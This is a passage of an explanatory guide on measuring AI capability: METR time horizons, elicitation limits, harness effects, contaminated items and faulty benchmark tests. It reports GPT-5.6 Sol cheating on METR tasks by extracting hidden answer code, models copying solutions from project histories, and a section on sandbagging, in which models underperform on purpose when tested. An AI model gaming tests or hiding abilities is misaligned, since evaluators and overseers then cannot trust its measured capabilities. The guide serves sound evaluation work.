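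The Princeton researchers want evaluators to publish the variation between runs on each task and to stop presenting single-run results as proof of reliable capability. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from a limited set of benchmarks. But *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests models on a separate set of simulated networks, also found high variance between runs.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

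METR has few runs of any one long task, so it places many tasks on a common scale, the time each takes human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length on this scale at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts.

METR therefore starts by timing people. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from about a second to more than 20 hours. For most of them, METR hired skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of their successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary mean. Where it had no usable times, it relied mainly on estimates by researchers or outside experts. When METR introduced the suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times (METR, 2026).

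The model then attempts each task several times, currently six, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Each task from a large family of similar tasks counts for less in the fit.

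On the older suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58, so the curve predicts 71% success on one-hour tasks and 39% on ten-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is a better guide to what readers can delegate, although the model still fails one time in five on tasks of that length.

The 80% figure is less well supported, though. Two parameters fix the entire curve, so results on hard tasks also move the estimate for easy ones. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) notes that better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve would give a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is not credible. METR estimates that actually measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with faults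 in far fewer than 1% of them.

Sparse data can also distort the estimated 50% horizon. The suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. The critique *How to game the METR plot* shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but none between two and four hours. The curve put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model solved most of the one-to-two-hour tasks.

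METR calculates the confidence interval by resampling. It draws task families at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Unlike the interval for The Last Ones, this one accounts for the choice of tasks, to the extent that the existing tasks resemble others METR might have used.

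On the older suite, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the post on limitations, the author says they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Pairing makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise, but the author still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

In January 2026, METR switched from a suite of 170 tasks to one of 228, which allowed a partial check on its earlier intervals. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and its interval narrowed to between 170 and 729 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Of the seven models with both estimates in METR's table, only one, a version of GPT-4, had a new estimate outside its earlier interval. The check is partial because the two suites overlap heavily, and a new set of tasks might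 have moved the estimates further.

### At the edge of the task suite

METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the test suite are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes people more than 30 hours. The upper end of the interval is therefore an extrapolation. METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

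The upper end of the interval grows quickly because a strong model fails few of the long tasks, and some resamples leave out most of those failures. The curve then stays high for longer tasks, and its 50% point can be well beyond the longest task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. AISI had the same problem with its time horizons for cyber tasks. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

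Near this edge, the results also depend on how METR fits the curve. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which had penalized steep slopes and made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Resampling could not have revealed the mistake, because every resample used the same procedure.

Later that month, METR (2026) published a set of alternative analyses. For Opus 4.6, which stood at 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction, they gave:

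| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Treat every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the top row, extra successes shorten the model's horizon because they make the curve steeper. Occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction for human times matters because those times are rough. METR found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are likely the ones whose lengths METR overestimated most.

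According to these analyses, reasonable choices generally give estimates inside the published interval, and all four do. But all four estimates are lower than 12 hours, which suggests that the 12-hour estimate is biased upwards. The size of the bias is unclear. METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% due to errors in the human times alone.

METR has more confidence in the trend across models than in any single horizon. If every human completion time were recorded as twice its true length, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time horizons take to double would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Tom Cunningham pointed out that if METR has systematically misjudged its longest tasks, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The doubling time also depends on the mix of tasks.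 For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days on the older suite to 131 on the newer one.

### One model, three time horizons

The most extreme case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under different scoring rules:

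| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | not reported |

Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it could not have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with ability it may not have. Discarding them assumes they were much like the remaining attempts, and it also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

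The highest estimate is almost seven times the upper end of the standard interval. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" might reasonably have taken 40 hours as a ceiling, but the interval did not account for uncertainty about the scoring rule. METR published the three results together and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research.

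### What a time horizon does not mean

METR has tried repeatedly to correct misreadings of its chart. A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes METR as testing how long AI systems can handle difficult tasks autonomously. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* equates a model's horizon with "the longest task that the model can complete", although a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon and may still solve some longer ones. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, correctly labels the chart as showing 50% success but then says it shows the length of work that AI "can complete reliably".

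These slips of wording could lead to expensive decisions. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that some chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, and that techno-optimists cite the chart as evidence that human-level AI is close. In its post on limitations, METR warns that people cannot delegate every task shorter than the horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

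The human times also come from contractors who were new to the task. Someone who already knows a project might finish the same work much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon does not correspond to a day of that person's job. The horizon varies with the type of work too. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer visually.

AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what a complete statement of a time horizon would contain. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task in its test setup, the model would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. That statement is too long for a headline, but a reader who sees only "16 minutes" cannot recover any of the conditions. METR's report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at least put the range first, giving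 a horizon between 75 and 350 minutes before the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes.

METR updated its measurements again in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. An average over coding and judgement tasks would depend heavily on how many of each METR included.

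## Elicitation limits: when a score is a lower bound

When a model completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, the testers know that it can do so with the tools and tokens it was given. They learn less from a failure, because the model may lack the skill, or it may have run out of tokens, misread the prompt, refused, or needed a tool that a real user would have given it. According to AISI, no model completed the attack on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no successes for any model, and more attempts would only have narrowed the interval around zero.

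For this reason, evaluators often call a score a lower bound:

score with the tested setup ≤ score with the best setup a user could assemble

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best setup. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory bug) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With a new harness from a project called Naptime, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it had several. The 5% may have accurately measured the model in its original setup, but it greatly understated what the model could do with better software.

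The inequality holds for true success rates, but a measured score also contains sampling error. In the hypothetical troubleshooting test, the Wilson interval starts at 70%, so "at least 78%" would be too strong, and the result supports something closer to "at least 70% on similar questions".

### Settings that change a score

An agent's score can depend heavily on its token budget. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and that some tasks took 50 million. On software engineering tasks, success rates rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets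 to understand what recent models can do. Because agents run out of tokens on long tasks first, while still getting a full attempt at short ones, a capped budget can make a measured time horizon too short.

Extra attempts help less than the formula for independent attempts predicts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering, in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for the model, the formula would give 96% for four attempts.

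An evaluator can calculate exact limits on how much outright refusals lowered a score. If six of the troubleshooting model's answers marked wrong were refusals, its score without refusals would be between 78.3% (if it got all six wrong) and 83.3% (if it got all six right). Subtler refusals, such as deliberately vague answers, are harder to count, and evaluators may have to read the transcripts to find them.

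Even the connection to the model can affect its score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on the agent benchmark tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Epoch also ran open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies, and GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch counted as wrong in this experiment after three retries.

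Prompt wording had no clear effect in another of Epoch's tests. With different prompts and temperatures, the open model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch said the differences were not statistically significant on 198 questions and that repeating the same setup produced a similar spread. The Decoder reported that the results varied "depending on configuration" but left out this caveat, so its readers would attribute to the settings a difference that may be noise.

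### Harness effects and the sampling margin

Epoch found much larger effects from the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. At an accuracy of about 70%, the sampling margin for 500 items is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 4 points either side. A 95% interval around either score would therefore extend only about a third of the way to the score another team might get with a different harness.

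Adding 11 points to the interval would not be a reliable correction, because Epoch's figures are the largest gaps among the harnesses it tried (three, in the chart that The Decoder describes), and a fourth might produce a higher score than any of them. Epoch also found that harnesses matter more for weaker models, so the gap for one model is a poor estimate of the gap for another.

Epoch AI recommends using a standardized harness to compare models, and leading commercial products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Tailoring a harness to each model makes direct comparisons difficult. Changing a harness can also distort comparisons over time. Epoch warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so part of any improvement between earlier and later scores may come from the harness.

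### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines a model's score for a level as the ratio of the human baseline's number of moves to the model's, squared. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, so a total of 62.7% does not mean that the model solved 62.7% of the games.

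The foundation originally tested models with as little surrounding software as possible. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to this choice. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

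When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it with both approaches on a set of 55 games that it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
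| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness, which can be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the conditions were equal. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own memory features, and Astra scored 99.9% when playing with the features that OpenAI designed for it. A company that plans to build a product on Astra would care more about the 99.9%, since it could use the same features.

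ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences in the adapter column may be due to chance, and 99.9% is the best of six results. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%.

OpenAI's announcement said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%. Its results table put that figure in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own harness for Astra, with two changed settings that did not specifically target the benchmark, but did not mention there that the other models had used a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread through the press, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage repeated it without the caveat. The caveat was short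 enough to fit in a headline, as in Buntz's (2026) launch-day article, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately and labels the harness for each.

### When "lower bound" is the wrong description

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model's successes came from that ability. Leaked answers violate this condition, as does cheating of the kind METR saw from GPT-5.6 Sol. A harness can violate it too. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, so its score is not evidence about any model.

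Most harnesses fall somewhere between a memory setting and a recording of the answers. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The paper concludes that gains on games the builders have seen do not carry over to unseen ones. But neither game it cites is among the three the builders targeted, so the example is better evidence that gains are uneven than that the builders overfitted.

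Testing on unseen items is still the right way to check a gain from a harness. If the gain carries over to those items, the harness has probably let the model use an ability it already had. Astra's 99.9% does well on this check because OpenAI's settings are general features and the games were not public. The score is reasonable evidence of what Astra can do with its memory features, but not without them.

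Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the makers of a harness, makes a weaker case. It reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The harness let the model search its own logs and run code, and the model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, so the score belongs to the model and harness together. The public set also has 25 games, whereas the official score comes from the unpublished games, so the comparison probably changes both the test and the harness.

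A genuine score can also overstate what the people a claim is about could get from a model. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time. The public version refuses such requests, so this figure is too high for an ordinary user, though it may be a lower bound for someone who gets around the safeguards.

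Weak elicitation of an older model can also exaggerate progress. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed an ExploitBench score for GPT-5.6 Sol from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Astra's 39.0% on recent vulnerabilities is about 7 times the lower score but about 3.4 times the higher one.

### Searching for a good setup without over-fitting

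Evaluators find better setups by trial and error, which can inflate the score if they tune on the final test items. The model in the earlier example answers 83% of 100 items correctly, and its benchmark accuracy from a single run has a standard error of 2.2 points. If an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts and reports the best result, the score will be about 3.4 points too high on average, because the highest of ten random draws is typically about 1.5 standard errors above the mean. The excess would disappear if the evaluator ran the winning prompt again.

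In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network recommends dividing the items into three separate sets. Evaluators experiment freely on two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score, without looking at them until tuning is finished. If the developer of the troubleshooting test held back 30 of its 120 questions, it would avoid the over-fitting, but the confidence interval would be about twice as wide. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark would need a smaller share of its items for tuning.

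METR (2024) set a similar rule for agents. Evaluators should make a good-faith effort to overcome an agent's real weaknesses on development tasks, then accept any real failures that remain in the final test. They could still correct spurious failures in that test, for example by fixing the problem and rerunning the task. METR also allowed them to count a spuriously failed run as a success, but a score that includes such runs is no longer strictly a lower bound, because the agent did not finish those tasks.

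AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. Within AISI, researchers also report the techniques that did not work. The International Network asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including the settings they discarded. For the final run, they should record the model version, the provider, the prompt, the reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on and any attempts to bypass them. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find what each model can do.

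The network also suggests using the small exploratory set to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores, in case the provider is serving a degraded version of the model. Five items can reveal only large faults, since a score of four out of five has a Wilson interval of 38% to 96%. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes a stronger check, in which it validated its setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 results.

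How thoroughly evaluators should search for capabilities depends on which threat they are worried about. AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of skill, expertise and computing power. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, evaluators need to find only the capabilities that people could elicit. A misaligned model acting alone might use abilities that no human tester had elicited.

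### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also do badly on purpose, perhaps because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this sandbagging, and they can imitate it with a password-locked model, which behaves like a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password.

*What Lies Beyond Perception*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, describes limits on detecting such concealment. If a locked model imitates the weaker one perfectly, no test of the unchanged model's behaviour can tell them apart. A prompt can recover the hidden skill only if the imitation is imperfect for that prompt. Otherwise, testers have to alter the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples) or adding random noise to it. Noise usually makes a model worse, but it may disable the concealment before it destroys the skill, and the score then jumps. The paper notes that the jump is smaller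 on tasks that need deeper processing, because the skill itself breaks down at lower noise.

A rise in the score is therefore evidence of concealment, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence of honesty. Fine-tuning has a different limit, because Barnett and Thiergart point out that it needs training examples. It might therefore bring out a hidden skill at exploiting known kinds of software flaw, but not kinds that humans haven't discovered. None of this shows how often models in ordinary use conceal abilities.

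### Vague and specific caveats

The caveat "results may understate capability" applies to almost every evaluation, so it does not help readers tell a thorough test from a careless one. An AISI post on cyber time horizons, quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, includes both a general and a specific caveat. The general one is that "No single benchmark result should be read as a precise measure of AI capability". The specific one is that AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, and that without the cap their success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. Only the specific caveat gives the direction and cause of the error, and it suggests that the error is large. AISI also put the token budget in the caption of its chart, where people who copy the chart are more likely to keep it.

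For the invented troubleshooting test, a specific caveat might read:

*The model answered 94 of 120 questions correctly, with one attempt per question, a basic question-and-answer harness without tools, and a limit of 20,000 tokens. It refused six questions, which we marked wrong. Our last improvement, doubling the token limit, raised the score by five points. We did not try fine-tuning, web search or repeated attempts.*

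The gain from the last improvement shows whether the score was still climbing when the testers stopped. If the last doubling of the token budget added five points, another might well add more, but a gain of half a point would suggest that tokens were no longer the main constraint. This inference can fail. On The Last Ones, raising the budget from 5 million to 10 million tokens would not have produced any completed attacks, even though models could complete the attack with a larger budget. Counting completed steps might have revealed progress. A plateau in the score as tokens increase also does not rule out a large gain from a different harness, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% showed, so the caveat also has to name what the testers did not try.

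## Contaminated and faulty benchmark items

A benchmark score is biased if the model has already seen the answers or if the scoring marks correct answers wrong. Better elicitation cannot fix either problem, because both lie in the items themselves.

Contamination often starts with the source of the items. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and many developers train their models on such public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem from the web framework Django whose hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model could have learned that from Django's release notes, so keeping the benchmark's own files out of the training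 data would not have been enough to prevent contamination.

ISED describes a less direct route to contamination, in which developers use released test items to generate synthetic training data. The model is then trained on examples that closely resemble the test items, but not on the items themselves.

Some models find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the software projects' change histories. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the later part of each project's history and blocks network access.

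### Looking for contamination

Some benchmark authors put a distinctive marker, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. This works only if developers check for the string, and it misses any copy or discussion of the items that lacks the string.

Another approach is to get a model to recite the answers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per problem to elicit SWE-bench Verified material from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID. Recitation is strong evidence that a model has seen that problem, but failure to recite is weak evidence that it hasn't, since a model may benefit from a solution it cannot quote. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so its results don't show what share of the 500 problems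 each model had seen.

Developers can search their own training data for benchmark items, but outsiders cannot. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, in its training data. It then altered the questions or images in 100 items, trying to keep the difficulty the same. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored slightly higher on the altered items, the opposite of what memorization would produce. Finding an item in the training data therefore does not prove that it raised the score. But the altered items may have been slightly easier, which would hide an effect, and a model that learned a general method from the originals would do well on both versions. Anthropic also found a large fraction of the images from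 MMMU-Pro, a test with many images, in its data, but it could not easily create equivalent items, so it left that score out.

Held-out items, whose answers the developer has never received, allow a more direct comparison. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, has such a set because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's results on both parts:

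| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch says neither difference is statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for the ten-point gap runs from about −4 to +25, and a comparison of this size could reliably detect only a gap of about 21 points or more. The result is compatible with either no contamination or a good deal of it. In Tier 4, the difference is in the opposite direction, as it was for an older OpenAI model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among the 20 held out.

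Evaluators can also write items after a model's training data ends. This keeps verbatim copies out of the training data, at least until developers train the next model, but material that helps solve a new problem may already be published. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. A lower score on new items is also ambiguous evidence of contamination, because the new items may simply be harder.

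### How far contamination could move a score

An evaluator who has only the measured score can reverse the calculation from the leaky troubleshooting test. If a share f of the items leaked and the model answered all of those correctly, then

accuracy on unseen items = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − f)

If a model's measured accuracy is 80%, 20% of the items leaked (f = 20%), and the model answered every leaked item correctly, then it got 75% of the unseen items right. This is a lower bound for that value of f. If the model answered only 90% of the leaked items correctly, the same measured accuracy implies that it got 77.5% of the unseen items right.

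The calculation requires f, which evaluators rarely know. At f = 40%, the same 80% score would imply 67%. Using 75% as an estimate for the whole benchmark also assumes that the leaked items were no harder than the others. In the worst case, the model would have failed every leaked item without the leak and scored 60%. The bound is also invalid if training on the leaked items helped the model answer similar items that were supposedly unseen.

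Leaks matter less for high scores than for low ones. With f = 20%, a measured 30% falls to 12.5%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to the *Overview* page of the same summary. Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each solution came from memory, looking for signs such as verbatim code and comments. Filtering at the reference threshold removed 8–15% of the problems in the SWE-bench tests and shrank the lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, according to the summary's *SWE-bench* page. Even if 15% of the Verified problems had leaked, the bound would be 92.8%. The filter could still miss solutions where the model remembers the idea behind a fix and writes it in its own words.

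A narrow interval can exclude the correct figure, as in the leaky troubleshooting test. The Wilson interval for 80% on 1,000 items is 77% to 82%, which leaves out the 75% from that example. An evaluator who thinks that at most 20% of the items leaked could instead start from the worst case, in which the model answered all 200 leaked items correctly and 600 of the 800 unseen ones. The interval for the unseen items is then 72% to 78%, so a range of 72% to 82% would cover everything from no effect to the full effect, including sampling error at each end. The range must be reported with the words "if at most 20% of items leaked", because its lower end depends on that assumption.

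### Three audits and their denominators

Faulty items can be common even in benchmarks that experts have checked. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and Epoch later estimated that 5–10% still had errors. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the problems in its own audit had flawed tests or descriptions. But it had audited only 138 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. The three audits used different denominators:

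| Benchmark | Items | Items examined in depth | Faulty items | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | full set | 147 | 42% |

The 16% figure is correct only if the other 362 problems in SWE-bench Verified have no faults, which nobody has shown. The audit also selected problems that a model often failed. A test that accepts bad code would rarely make a model fail, so the audit was unlikely to find such tests. Of the 138 problems audited, 35.5% had tests that demanded particular implementation details, such as a function name that the description never mentioned, and 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. Both kinds of test reject correct work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs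 would not be merged into main* (2026), in which project maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed the tests, suggests that some tests also accept bad code.

If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it passed at least 51 of them. OpenAI had called such problems "extremely difficult or impossible", and found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model could pass such problems by guessing the unstated details or remembering them. The auditors may also have been too strict.

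OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while software engineers found 249. The best score had risen over eight months from 23.3% to 80.3% (587 tasks).

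These figures show that models can pass many of the broken tasks. If they could pass none, the highest possible score would be 73% with 200 broken tasks or 66% with 249. A model that passed 587 tasks must have passed at least 56 of the 200, or 105 of the 249. Tests that check too little would explain some of these passes, but the agent review listed that as the main fault in only about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. That leaves at least about 26 passes by the agent review's count, or 36 by the engineers', on tasks with another main fault, such as overly strict tests or missing requirements. Some of those tasks may also have had lenient tests, since the engineers often chose several labels. To pass the others, the model must have guessed the hidden requirements, memorized them or looked them up, unless the reviewers were wrong to call the tasks broken.

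OpenAI may also have undercounted lenient tests, because its filter drew on traces of failed attempts. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks and found many tests that barely checked the required feature. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. The audit also found a test that passes only if the code wrongly reports that the number 3 is in a list that doesn't contain it.

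### Faults in opposite directions

A test that rejects correct answers makes a score too low, and one that accepts wrong answers makes it too high. If a share r of items rejects every answer and a share w accepts every answer, then

accuracy on sound items = (measured accuracy − w) / (1 − r − w)

The contamination formula is the case where r is zero and the leaked items take the place of w. For a measured accuracy of 80%:

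| Faulty items | Accuracy on sound items |
|---|---|
| 20% reject every answer | 100% |
| 20% accept every answer | 75% |
| 10% of each kind | 87.5% |

"A fifth of the items are faulty" is true in all three rows, so readers learn little from it unless the evaluator also says whether the faults raise or lower the score. Equal numbers of the two faults cancel out only when the measured score is 50%.

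For SWE-bench Pro, it is partly unknown whether the broken tasks raise or lower scores. A model that passed 587 tasks, a score of 80.3%, could have passed anywhere from 70% of the sound tasks (if it passed all 249 broken ones) to 100%. The sampling interval around its score is much narrower, at 77% to 83%.

The appropriate caveat may differ between models on the same benchmark. An overly strict test rejects a valid fix that uses a different function name, which lowers the model's score, but a contaminated model that has memorized the expected name passes. OpenAI found evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified, where models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests. A general warning that scores "may understate capability" would be wrong for those models.

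The faults in FrontierMath appear to have mostly lowered scores. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores then rose "across the board" while the rankings stayed similar. So earlier comparisons between models were more reliable than earlier statements about how many hard problems each could solve.

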